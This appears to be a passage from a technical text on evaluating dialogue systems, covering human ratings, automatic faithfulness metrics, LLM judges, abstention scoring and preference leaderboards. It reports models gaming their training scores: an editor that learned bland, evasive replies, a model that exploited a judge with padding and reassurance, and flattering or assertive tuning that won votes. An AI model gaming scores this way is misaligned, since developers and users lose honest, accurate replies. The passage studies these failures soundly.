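These methods took an average of four to six hours of paid work for each chatbot when workers gave scores or labels, and for each pair of chatbots and question otherwise. At the end of the chats, workers gave the full BlenderBot an average score of 4.19 and the smaller model 3.97, from about 68 conversations with each. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, confirming a difference of that size would take about 320 conversations with each model.

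The length of each conversation also affects the ratings. When workers chose between the first replies, they preferred the smaller model 74% of the time, apparently because it more often opened with "Hi" or "Hello". The advantage disappeared after the greeting. At the end of a chat, workers' overall scores followed their opinion of the last few replies more closely than their opinion of the early ones, so a chat that starts badly may still score well if it improves.

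### LaMDA: separate scores for quality, safety and support

Developers who care about accuracy can ask raters to judge it separately. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) describes three sets of ratings, including quality and safety. Quality adds interestingness to the earlier average of sensibleness and specificity. A reply is interesting if it is likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity. Five crowd workers judge each reply, and at least three must agree that it has a given quality. For safety, three workers check each reply against a list of objectives, such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias.

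Groundedness is the share of replies making claims about the outside world that authoritative sources support. Informativeness is the number of those supported replies as a share of all replies. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 replies, 40 of them make claims, and sources support 30 of the 40. Groundedness is then 75% and informativeness 30%. If the chatbot replaces its ten unsupported replies with "That's a great idea", groundedness rises to 100% but informativeness stays at 30%. Reporting both keeps a developer from assuming that a chatbot with higher groundedness gives more supported information.

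Three workers decide whether a reply makes factual claims and whether they can verify those claims from a known source. To create training data, Google gave workers a search tool and asked them to look up the model's claims and rewrite its replies with supported information and links. Claims about the chatbot's invented life were exempt, so "I baked three cakes last week" needed no source. An unsupported story about a husky under the fence might be exempt too.

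Google used the ratings to fine-tune the model, which learned to predict the quality and safety scores of its own candidate replies. The program discards candidates that look unsafe and ranks the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The model also learned to look up its claims before answering. In one test, when a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model drafted a reply that she had inspired the painter Miró. But Miró was active until the late 1960s, and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. After searching, the model replied that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, and gave a link.

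Fine-tuning improved all three sets of scores, but by different amounts relative to people:

- Quality came close to the level of crowd workers writing their own replies. Sensibleness reached 92.3%, and interestingness exceeded the crowd workers' score, though they had little training or incentive to be interesting.
- Safety improved significantly, whereas making the model larger had hardly helped. It remained well below the crowd workers' level.
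- Groundedness reached 73.2%, still far behind crowd workers who could search. The model provided links in 65% of the replies that needed them.

Google measured quality on 1,477 short conversations, safety on 1,458 provocative messages and groundedness on 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia. Because each score comes from different replies, we can't tell how many replies were both interesting and unsupported. A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot engages people with false claims needs to collect all the ratings on the same replies.

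### Do people who enjoy a chat notice its errors?

The main criticism of engagingness ratings is that people who are enjoying a conversation rarely check facts, so a fluently stated error doesn't lower the chatbot's rating. The draft about Gascoigne and Miró was specific and interesting, and few raters would have known that it was false.

In the ABC-Eval study, students rated their own conversations with chatbots, and other people labelled the chatbots' factual errors and other behaviours. Finch and colleagues tested how well each label predicted the students' ratings of quality. Correct facts and factual errors were both poor predictors. The strongest predictors included violations of common sense, irrelevance, failures of empathy and self-contradiction.

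We would expect this result if people lower their ratings only for errors they recognise. Most people would notice a chatbot that says huskies lay eggs, but fewer would notice one that says they weigh 100 pounds. The result has other possible explanations. One of the four chatbots made factual errors in less than 1% of its replies, and rare errors can't explain much of the variation in ratings even if each one bothers somebody. The students also chatted without a set topic, so they may not have cared much about facts. Finch and colleagues didn't ask the students whether they had noticed the errors.

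In Li and colleagues' test on Wizard of Wikipedia, readers judged which of two speakers was more knowledgeable. They chose the retrieval chatbot with access to Wikipedia over the one without it only 49% of the time. Both chatbots picked replies that people had written, so both probably sounded well informed. Similarly, the workers in Paranjape and Manning's study preferred a reply that got the date of a parliamentary rule wrong, though that was one illustrative example. A cleaner test would show two groups of raters the same conversation with one fact changed, then compare the scores.

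One reply to the criticism is that engagingness ratings were never meant to test truth, and that other raters can do so reliably when given sources. Evidence on agreement supports this. Fan and colleagues' two annotators nearly always agreed on whether a source supported a claim. Shuster and colleagues and Adolphs and colleagues used the same yes-or-no questions to evaluate the same model. They found similar rates of false content but very different engagingness figures.

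A single measure can also combine the two judgements. *LaMDA* defines a reply as helpful only if the user has checked its information independently, found it correct and considers it helpful. This takes longer than rating on a scale, but a pleasant reply gets no credit if its information is wrong. The method suits chatbots that give information better than those that offer company, because many good replies from a companion contain nothing to check.

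### Longer conversations with current assistants

The chats in Smith and colleagues' study lasted 12 messages and those in the ABC-Eval study about 30, all with chatbots far weaker than today's assistants. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the main difficulties have changed. Current assistants' mistakes are less obvious, and raters may need to follow a conversation for longer to notice them.

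In Fan and colleagues' tests, the error rate on questions that needed citations rose in later turns, partly because the assistants repeated their earlier mistakes. People who rate only the last reply might miss where an error began. If they rate the whole conversation at the end, they may give the early replies too little weight, assuming the recency effect that Smith and colleagues found also applies to longer conversations. Rating each reply, and having a second person check a sample of its claims against sources, would address both problems but take more work.

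Other faults appear only over several conversations. Raters in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study liked the models' sympathetic replies, although most of the replies followed one template. A person who rates a single reply can't notice the template, but someone who confides in the same assistant every week might. Developers of companion chatbots should therefore ask the same people again after several weeks.

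Ratings from real use have a similar weakness. Users who tried OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers had doubts. Finch and Choi's expert also rated the Alexa chatbots more harshly than their users did. Experts may predict users' immediate reactions poorly but still notice a problem before users do, so a developer should investigate when the two groups disagree instead of averaging their ratings. Public leaderboards, where visitors choose between two assistants' replies, collect only users' immediate reactions.

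## Measuring knowledge and faithfulness automatically

People need hours to rate one version of a chatbot, and a developer may train dozens of versions. Automatic scoring is fast enough to run on all of them, and a developer can also train a model to raise its score. A score is only useful if it agrees with careful human judgement, and training on it can weaken that agreement.

### Counting shared words

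The simplest scores count the words that a reply shares with a reference text. Wiki F1, which uses the opening of a Wikipedia article, is one of these. Shuster and colleagues used three others to test their retrieval chatbots, all based on the same formula:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the reference text)

The first, unigram F1, compares the single words (unigrams) in the chatbot's reply with those in the reply a person wrote at the same point in the conversation. Knowledge F1 compares the chatbot's reply with the source sentence that the person used. Rare F1 also compares the chatbot's reply with the person's, but ignores common words, because unrelated texts can share many words like "the" and "is". Shuster and colleagues ranked the dataset's words by frequency and counted as rare the least frequent ones that together make up half of the text.

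Suppose someone announces that they have a new husky puppy. A person who can see the sentence "Huskies howl more often than they bark" replies, "Congratulations! Huskies love to howl, so warn your neighbours." The chatbot replies, "Congratulations! Huskies howl more than they bark."

- **Unigram F1:** The chatbot's seven words and the person's nine have three in common, which gives 2 × 3 / (7 + 9) = 0.38.
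- **Knowledge F1:** The chatbot's seven words and the source's seven have six in common, which gives 2 × 6 / (7 + 7) = 0.86.
- **Rare F1:** Suppose the rare words are "congratulations", "huskies", "howl", "bark", "warn" and "neighbours". The chatbot used four of them and the person five, with three in common, which gives 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) = 0.67.

The table scores this reply and four others from 0 to 100, treating "fence", "dig" and "howling" as rare too.

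| Reply | Unigram F1 | Knowledge F1 | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Congratulations! Huskies howl more than they bark." | 38 | 86 | 67 |
| "Congratulations! Huskies bark more than they howl." (false) | 38 | 86 | 67 |
| "Huskies howl more often than they bark." (copied source) | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| "Congratulations! Check your fence because huskies dig." (true) | 38 | 14 | 44 |
| "Has it started howling yet?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

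The false reply scores the same as the true one because it contains the same words. Copying the source gives a perfect Knowledge F1. The advice about the fence is true and useful, but its Knowledge F1 is low because the person happened to choose a different fact. The question about howling scores zero because "howling" and "howl" count as different words.

The same weakness appears in real data. On Wizard of Wikipedia, human replies have a Knowledge F1 of only 35.9. Shuster and colleagues' BART model scored 17.7 without a source, 26.0 when it retrieved its own passages and 61.2 when they gave it the source sentence the person had used. The rise from 17.7 to 26.0 suggests the model was using relevant facts. But at 61.2 it was copying far more than people do, so a higher score isn't necessarily better.

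### Asking whether the reply follows from the source

An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. Developers train it on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). To score attribution, they use the probability it assigns to the source entailing the reply. A good entailment model would distinguish "huskies howl more than they bark" from "huskies bark more than they howl", which the word-overlap scores can't do. But no source entails "Congratulations!", so the model may give a friendly reply a lower score.

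Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, tested how well such scores work on conversation. Their benchmark, BEGIN, contains about 12,000 replies from four models, each trained on three datasets of conversations with sources. Three annotators sorted each reply into one of three classes by majority vote. About 70% of the replies were not fully attributable to their source, 23.5% were fully attributable, and 6.4% were generic, such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic". They kept generic replies separate because admitting ignorance is better than making something up.

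They then compared these labels with several automatic scores. The scores based on word overlap or similarity in meaning were usually higher for attributable replies, but the scores of the three classes overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them. Generic replies typically scored lower than unsupported ones, so a developer who chose a model by these scores could end up with one that invents facts instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

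The entailment models had to sort the replies into the three classes. Dziri and colleagues scored them with another kind of F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results. The best model scored 46 out of 100. Always answering "not attributable" would score about 27, but individual annotators matched the majority label with a precision of 96%. Models trained on a standard entailment dataset reached only 35 or 36. The best model was trained on 8,000 examples made for this task, some of them by swapping names or reversing who did what in the source.

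Copying also distorted the scores. Unsupported replies that reused phrases from the source scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased it. A chatbot that paraphrases well, as the human wizards had been asked to do, would therefore score lower than one that copies a sentence and changes the date.

Long sources made all the scores less reliable. The sources averaged 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in the film conversations and 271 in Topical-Chat. On the last two, supported and unsupported replies received nearly the same scores. For word overlap, this is largely because a 15-word reply taken entirely from a 215-word source can't score above 2 × 15 / (15 + 215), or 13 out of 100. Assistants that search the web often read far longer documents. The entailment models in BEGIN are small by current standards, so the figure of 46 is a poor guide to what a current model could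 do.

### What happens when a model trains on its own score

Chawla and colleagues used an entailment model to study the conflict between attribution and specificity, by which they mean how well a reply fits the conversation. They scored the two qualities like this:

- attribution = log p(entailment | source, reply)
- specificity = log p(reply | conversation), according to DialoGPT

The specificity score is a weak point because it relies on DialoGPT's probability for a reply. The same kind of likelihood led the chatbots of 2015 to say "I don't know", so the score can favour the generic replies it is supposed to penalise.

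They first showed how easily a model can raise one score while lowering the other. They took a version of T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and deleted some of the words in its input before it replied. Deleting words from the conversation raised attribution and lowered specificity, because the model had little input left except the source. Deleting words from the source had the opposite effect, and neither change made the model better at conversation.

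A program that pastes in the source gets the highest attribution score, and DialoGPT's own reply, written without seeing the source, gets the highest specificity score. Chawla and colleagues used these two as the ends of their scales, so each program scores 1 on one quality and 0 on the other. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, 2AS / (A + S), where *A* is attribution and *S* is specificity. This mean is 0 if either score is 0, so both programs get a combined score of 0.

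Next they tested whether a model does better if it plans its reply first. Their system, PLEDGE, takes the conversation and a source sentence, writes a short plan, and then writes a reply that follows it. The plan can be a list of keywords, such as "denmark edge sweden norway germany", a set of labels for features such as the reply's emotion, objectivity and closeness to the source, or both.

A second model, the editor, then improved the plan. To train it, Chawla and colleagues scored the human replies in the training data and took the plans behind the top 30% and the bottom 30%. The editor learned to replace parts of a plan that looked typical of the bottom group with parts typical of the top group. It could do this up to nine times before the first model wrote the reply. Editing therefore optimised the automatic scores, which planning alone never used.

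Three annotators also judged 100 replies from each version for specificity and attribution. The table gives the harmonic means.

| Version | Automatic scores | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword plan | 0.455 | 0.822 |
| Keyword plan, edited | 0.479 | 0.811 |
| Label plan | 0.466 | 0.787 |
| Label plan, edited | 0.490 | 0.787 |
| Both kinds of plan | 0.456 | 0.792 |
| Both kinds of plan, edited | 0.481 | 0.776 |
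| T5 without planning | 0.481 | 0.816 |

Editing raised the automatic score of every version, but the human score fell for two and stayed the same for the third. The version with the highest automatic score was among the worst according to people, and the version people liked best had the lowest automatic score in the table. The human differences are small, and the standard errors on the specificity and attribution ratings are about 0.02. The ratings are therefore not evidence that editing does harm, only that the automatic gains were no sign of better replies. Planning itself barely helped, since the best version beat plain T5 by only 0.006 with human judges.

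One conversation shows what the editor had learned. A person asks whether iguanas have teeth and whether their bite hurts, but the source sentence is only about their length. In the original reply, the chatbot says it isn't sure, then mentions that iguanas vary in length. The edited reply is "yes, they can range in length, including their tail." This is shorter, blander and closer to the source, so it probably scores higher on both measures. But it no longer admits that the chatbot isn't sure, and the new "yes" sounds like an answer to the question about biting.

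The human replies had an automatic harmonic mean of 0.231, lower than that of any model tested except the two extreme programs. Training a model to raise this score would therefore move it away from how people talk.

Any metric can become unreliable when a developer trains a model to score well on it. People check a metric on ordinary replies, where a higher score usually means a better reply. Training then pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of reply that nobody checked. If the metric has a flaw, such as scoring short, bland text too highly, exploiting the flaw is often easier than improving the replies. A developer can still use the metric to spot problems, but needs a different measure, preferably human ratings, to confirm that the training has improved the replies.

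### Scoring engagingness automatically

Some programs also predict how engaging people will find a reply. In *Predictive Engagement*, Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on conversations that people had rated as a whole. Few ratings of single replies existed, so they gave every reply the score of its conversation. This meant that a dull line in a good chat counted as engaging. They then fine-tuned the classifier on 300 pairs of messages and replies that people had labelled.

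On replies written by people, the classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.53 with human ratings of quality. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) On replies written by a chatbot, the correlation fell to between 0.06 and 0.09. Most of the chatbot's replies were off topic, and people give low ratings to replies that make no sense, however lively they are. A separate score for relevance had a correlation of 0.55 on the chatbot's replies and 0.14 on people's. Across all the replies, the average of the two scores matched human ratings best.

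*ENDEX* (2022) uses Reddit reactions instead of human labels. It treats a post as engaging if it drew many replies and upvotes relative to its thread's popularity, and if the replies were emotional and detailed. A model trained on 80,000 such examples had average correlations of 0.23 to 0.60 with people's ratings on four test sets. On one of them, a rule that only checks whether a reply contains a question did better than *ENDEX* (a correlation of 0.32). It did much worse on the other three.

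Large language models removed the need for special training. In *MEEP*, Ferron, Shore and colleagues (2023) asked versions of GPT-3.5 to score replies for engagingness. Their prompt defined an engaging reply as one that is varied, interesting and specific to the conversation, encourages the other person to respond and doesn't make them feel like an outsider. The best correlation with people's ratings was 0.57 on one set of English conversations, compared with 0.29 for *ENDEX*. On another set, the best correlation was only 0.24.

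None of these scores measures whether a statement is true. "My husky got under our fence twice" is specific, personal and likely to draw a response, so a chatbot that invents the story would probably score well. A developer who uses one of these scores needs a separate check on facts.

### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a language model to score conversations on any quality they can describe. They give the model the conversation, a definition of the quality and a scale. This works better for some qualities than others.

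Automatic judges do best when they can compare two texts. *SimXAI* (2026) tested one on two assistants that explain the predictions of other programs. The judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether a reply matched the output of the tool the assistant had used. When judging whether a user's question depended on the earlier conversation, it agreed with them about 90% of the time for one assistant and 77% for the other.

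The judges do worse on qualities that depend on how a conversation feels. In *StoryMI* (2026), which generates therapy conversations, their scores correlated with people's at 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, but close to zero for coherence, naturalness, empathy and keeping to the therapeutic method. The human raters agreed well about the method, with a kappa of 0.79, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlation there.

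Some evidence is more encouraging. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports that language models' ratings correlate very highly with people's on several qualities, including coherence. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests programming assistants that talk to users, an automatic judge reached a kappa of 0.70 with people on naturalness and 0.51 on coherence. It also ranked pairs of systems in the same order as people 100% of the time on naturalness and 84% on coherence. A judge can rank systems better than it scores single conversations because its errors partly cancel out when averaged over many. But these percentages cover only pairs that people rated significantly differently, and two similar versions of a system are harder to rank.

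The newest chatbots are hard to judge because most of their replies are good. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional support, people gave one system high ratings almost every time. The automatic judge gave exactly the same score as people for 86.7% of replies, yet kappa was only 0.19, because two raters who nearly always give top marks would often agree by chance. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for overall quality correlated with people's at 0.63 on human-written replies but not at all on model-written ones. Adding more randomly chosen rated examples to the prompt raised the correlation on model-written replies to 0.66. A developer should therefore check a judge on replies like those of the chatbot being tested, and include human-rated examples in the judge's prompt.

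Small judges do considerably worse. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, describe a competition to predict students' ratings of their chats with six assistants, using only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The best entry was the organisers' own baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a simple prompt. Its correlation with the students' ratings averaged 0.17 over ten qualities, and was higher for overall quality, at 0.38. The organisers ignored minus signs when averaging, and keeping them for trust, skill and proactivity, where the correlations were negative, lowers the average to 0.12. One of the competing teams, in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025), found that the scorers it had trained did well on the practice data but worse on new conversations.

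Using a second judge doesn't solve the problem. *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the same systems. GPT-4o's average naturalness score was 4.44 and Claude's was 3.01, yet they ranked the systems almost identically. Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared directly, and a ranking they share may still be wrong because judges can make the same mistakes. In the competition that Mendonça and colleagues describe, every automatic scorer favoured Mistral, which the students ranked much lower.

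An LLM judge's scores can also shift when its instructions change slightly. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with small changes to the scoring instructions, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They measured how much the changes affected the scoring and accepted values up to 0.10. When GPT-4o rated Topical-Chat replies, the value was 0.52 for engagingness and 0.07 for groundedness. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning cut the engagingness value to 0.06, but the groundedness scores became too noisy to pass the study's other test. No model passed both tests on every quality, so developers have to check a judge separately for each quality.

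### What a judge rewards

Training a chatbot on a judge's scores shows which responses the judge scores highly. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the next line of everyday conversations. In two versions, the reward came from a judge that compared the meaning and completeness of each line with those of the line a person had written. They chose these two criteria because the correlation between Claude Opus 4.5's scores and people's was above 0.5 for both, compared with about 0.35 for intention and style. To save money, they used a small model as the judge after checking that its scores matched Claude's fairly well.

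The judge's scores rose throughout training, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 for the version that reasoned before replying. Two people then compared 100 lines from each trained model with the human ones. The original model had won 36.5% of these comparisons, but the two versions trained on the judge's scores won none. Fine-tuning on the human lines, without the judge, raised the win rate to 47.25%.

The judge had rewarded long replies, repeated reassurance, needless questions and restating what the other person had just said. Some replies offered several alternatives in brackets. When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and rewarded suitable lengths, the model learned others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge would help, but the researchers didn't train the model with it as the judge and don't know how long it would have resisted new tricks.

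This is a more extreme version of what happened to Chawla and colleagues, whose editor exploited a score that favoured short, bland text. This judge favoured long, fussy text. In both cases the score went up, but human raters didn't find the replies any better. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, a second automatic measure also exposed the problem, because the models trained on the judge's scores gave a lower probability to lines written by people than the original model did.

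### Checking claims one at a time

The most thorough automatic check on facts splits a reply into separate claims, finds evidence for each and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. The result is a simple share:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims checked

Checking each claim separately can catch errors that a single score for the whole reply can miss, such as one false date among five correct facts. It also has the judge compare two texts, which is what judges do best. Fan and colleagues used a program that works this way to check current assistants' citations, and it agreed with human annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

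The method works less well on small talk. Suppose the chatbot tells the husky's owner, "Congratulations! Huskies howl more than they bark. I think the digging is the hardest part." A program can check the claim about howling, but "Congratulations!" isn't a claim. The last sentence is an opinion that also implies a fact, that huskies dig. A program that skips opinions will miss that fact, and one that checks them may mark the whole sentence as unsupported because no source contains the chatbot's opinion.

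Researchers differ on whether opinions need a source. The annotators for BEGIN were told to count personal stories and opinions as unsupported. Chawla and colleagues told theirs to check only objective information about the world and to mark replies without any as "not applicable". Under their rule, a remark like "I want to see that movie" needed no source. A chatbot that shares many opinions would look much less faithful under the first rule than under the second, so a score means little unless the developer states which rule was used.

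Factual precision is undefined for a reply with nothing to check, because the formula divides zero by zero. Counting such replies as 100% would give a perfect score to a chatbot that always says "That's nice!", and counting them as 0% would penalise every message of sympathy. It is better to leave them out and report how many there were, because a chatbot can raise both its factual precision and its groundedness by saying less.

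Claim checking also misses what a reply leaves out. If the owner writes that the puppy has eaten some grapes and the chatbot answers, "Some dogs eat grapes and never get ill," the checker would pass the reply because its only claim is true. Yet the reply might persuade the owner not to call a vet.

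## Turning two scores into one verdict

A developer can score two chatbots on engagingness and accuracy and still not know which to release, because each may lead on one score. This happened when Adolphs and colleagues compared ordinary retrieval with K2R, which writes a fact before the reply. The table repeats their ratings but gives the share of replies without false content, so a higher number is better in every column.

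| System | Engaging | Free of false content | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 52% | 36% | 44% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 66% | 84% | 75% |
| K2R | 53% | 93% | 73% |

The chatbot without retrieval came last on both scores, so any sensible rule for combining them ranks it last. Which of the other two wins depends on the rule.

### The same ratings, different winners

A weighted average gives engagingness a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and accuracy the rest:

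score = w × engagingness + (1 − w) × accuracy

Ordinary retrieval scores 13 points higher than K2R on engagingness and 9 points lower on accuracy. If engagingness has weight *w* and accuracy has weight 1 − *w*, ordinary retrieval wins when 13*w* > 9(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 9/22 (about 0.41). With equal weights, ordinary retrieval wins by 75 to 73. If accuracy counts twice as much as engagingness, K2R wins by 79.7 to 78.0.

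A developer can set a maximum acceptable rate of false content, reject every chatbot above it and pick the most engaging of the rest. If the maximum is 10%, the developer picks K2R, which has a rate of 7%, and rejects ordinary retrieval, which has a rate of 16%. If the maximum is 20%, both are acceptable and the developer picks ordinary retrieval because it is more engaging.

A developer can also plot each chatbot on a chart, with engagingness on one axis and accuracy on the other, instead of combining the scores. The developer can then rule out any chatbot that another one beats on both scores. Here that eliminates the chatbot without retrieval, and the choice between the remaining chatbots is left to the reader of the chart.

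With only 100 replies per system, these results are all uncertain. The 2-point lead in the equal average has a standard error of about 4 points, if the errors in the two scores are independent. K2R's 7% is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 14%, so the test didn't establish that K2R meets the 10% ceiling. If its true rate is 7%, a developer would need about 560 replies for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 10%. Stricter ceilings need longer tests. Even with no errors, it takes about 300 replies to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

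### Matching the rule to the stakes

A weighted average lets a gain in one score make up for a loss in the other. At the break-even weight of 9/22, one point of accuracy is worth about 1.4 points of engagingness. Averaging is a reasonable way to choose a chatbot when errors do little harm and are much alike, as when people chat about films for fun and the chatbot gets a release date wrong.

In an average, high engagement can offset factual errors. A chatbot that engages everybody but includes false content in half its replies also scores 75, the same as ordinary retrieval. SSA, the equal average of sensibleness and specificity, has the same weakness.

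Averages also depend on how the developer scales the scores. Suppose the developer stretches each score so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the test includes only K2R and ordinary retrieval, each gets a 1 on one score and a 0 on the other, so they tie at 0.5. Adding the chatbot without retrieval, which nobody would release, changes the scales, and ordinary retrieval then wins by 0.92 to 0.54. Fixed scales avoid this problem, though raters in different studies can still apply them differently.

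A floor suits questions where an error could hurt somebody, such as "My puppy just ate some grapes, is that bad?" Charm elsewhere should not make up for a wrong answer to that. But a slight change in the ceiling on errors can flip the verdict: ordinary retrieval loses under a ceiling of 15% and wins under one of 17%. The developer should therefore base the ceiling on the likely harm and write it down before seeing any scores, because it is easy to find a ceiling that lets a preferred system pass.

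The floor should also apply to each kind of turn separately. For example, a test might have 900 turns of chit-chat, in which 1% of the replies contain something false, and 100 questions about pets' health, in which 40% do. The overall rate is 4.9%, well under a 10% limit, even though the chatbot is dangerous on the questions that matter most. A chatbot can also pass by answering fewer factual questions, so the developer needs to report how many it answered.

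For replies to "I just got a husky puppy", the developer could give engagingness most of the weight and set a looser limit on false claims. This requires sorting the test turns by type before scoring them, which a person or a classifier can do.

A chart is most useful when readers have different needs, as with a public benchmark or a company that makes both a companion and a medical assistant. It can also show when a disagreement about weights doesn't affect the choice of model. Among the six models in the earlier table from Shuster and colleagues, FiD-RAG with five passages beats two of the others on both scores and has the highest weighted average at every weight on engagingness up to about 0.78. Two developers who disagree over whether that weight should be 0.3 or 0.6 would therefore choose the same model. If they were choosing between K2R and ordinary retrieval, they would choose differently.

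All three rules use separate totals, so they can't show how many replies were both engaging and free of false content. For ordinary retrieval, that share is between 50% (66 + 84 − 100) and 66%. For K2R, it is between 46% and 53%. Ordinary retrieval probably does better, but the ranges overlap, so the developer has to count the replies that passed on both measures.

### When "I don't know" should score higher than a guess

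A penalty for wrong answers can also determine whether a chatbot should answer a question at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so the model does better by guessing, however small *p* is.

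Suppose two chatbots each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. (These numbers are invented.) One says "I don't know" to all 30. The other guesses, and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. Under exam marking, the one that guesses wins by 76 to 70, so a developer who uses the test to choose between versions will keep the one that makes things up.

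To change this, let a wrong answer cost *k* points. A guess then earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is above 0, the score for "I don't know", only when p > k / (1 + k). To make abstaining the better choice below a confidence *t*, the developer sets k / (1 + k) equal to *t* and solves for *k*:

k = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence required | Penalty for a wrong answer | Chatbot that abstains | Chatbot that guesses |
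|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 50% | 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 75% | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 70 | −140 |

The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 makes guessing worthwhile from 67% upwards.

Partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, giving *t* points for abstaining makes *t* the break-even confidence. Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used one method or the other.

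Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score replies from 1 to 10, and judging by its instructions, an admission of ignorance might score below a fair answer containing invented facts. The researchers therefore doubt that adding more tests for hallucination will help much while the main tests reward guessing. They want each question in the main tests to state the required confidence and the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is unstated, its value determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores better. Once it is stated, a model that can judge its own chances does best by answering only when its confidence is above the required level.

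The last condition is hard to meet. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers don't always come from random guessing and that confident answers can be wrong. A model that has learned a popular misconception will state it whatever the penalty, because the penalty only discourages answers in which the model has low confidence. The same paper notes that automatic marking by exact match can reject a valid answer that is missing from the list of accepted ones. Heavy penalties make such marking errors more damaging. At a penalty of 9, a correct answer that the marker rejects scores −9 instead of +1.

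Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equal. A chatbot that gets a footballer's birthday wrong and one that calls grapes safe for dogs lose the same number of points. A developer can fix this by setting a separate penalty for each type of question. Their proposal also gives every "I don't know" the same score of 0, though one that sends the husky's owner to a vet is worth far more than a shrug. If a useful abstention earns *v* points, answering is worthwhile only when

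p > (v + k) / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses 9 points and sending the owner to a vet earns half a point, the chatbot should give its own answer only when it is more than 95% confident. Only abstentions that help should earn the half point, because otherwise a chatbot that says "I don't know" to everything would get half marks.

### One vote for everything

On a preference leaderboard, nobody sets a weight or a floor. Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, runs the best-known one. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better reply. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turns millions of votes into one score per model. If model A's score is *d* points above model B's, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

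P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Each vote combines engagingness, accuracy, tone and layout, and how much accuracy counts depends on how many errors the voters notice.

Researchers had reason to doubt that voters notice many errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores reflected many types of error but gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. In the same study, models wrote texts with different degrees of assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive texts, and the assertive tone skewed their judgements about errors. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2023, but they can produce a confident tone just as easily.

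Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured the effect of length and layout on the leaderboard itself in 2024. They added terms for style to the statistical model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each *z* measures a difference in style between the two replies, and each γ measures how much that difference sways voters. For length, *z* is the difference in tokens divided by the total. A difference of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40. The other terms count headings, bold phrases and lists.

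In an invented example, model B beats model A in 55% of votes, a log-odds of 0.2. B's replies are longer, and the length term accounts for 0.3. Without that advantage, the log-odds is −0.1, and B would win only about 47.5% of the time. In the real data, length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

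The correction can go too far, because longer replies are sometimes better, for example when they explain the steps of a calculation. The statistics can't separate a preference for useful detail from a preference for padding. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe their analysis as observational and suggest randomised trials. Such a trial would show voters the same content at two lengths.

Tone also affects the votes. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena's leaderboard. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the votes with their conversations, and said it would add the publicly available version.

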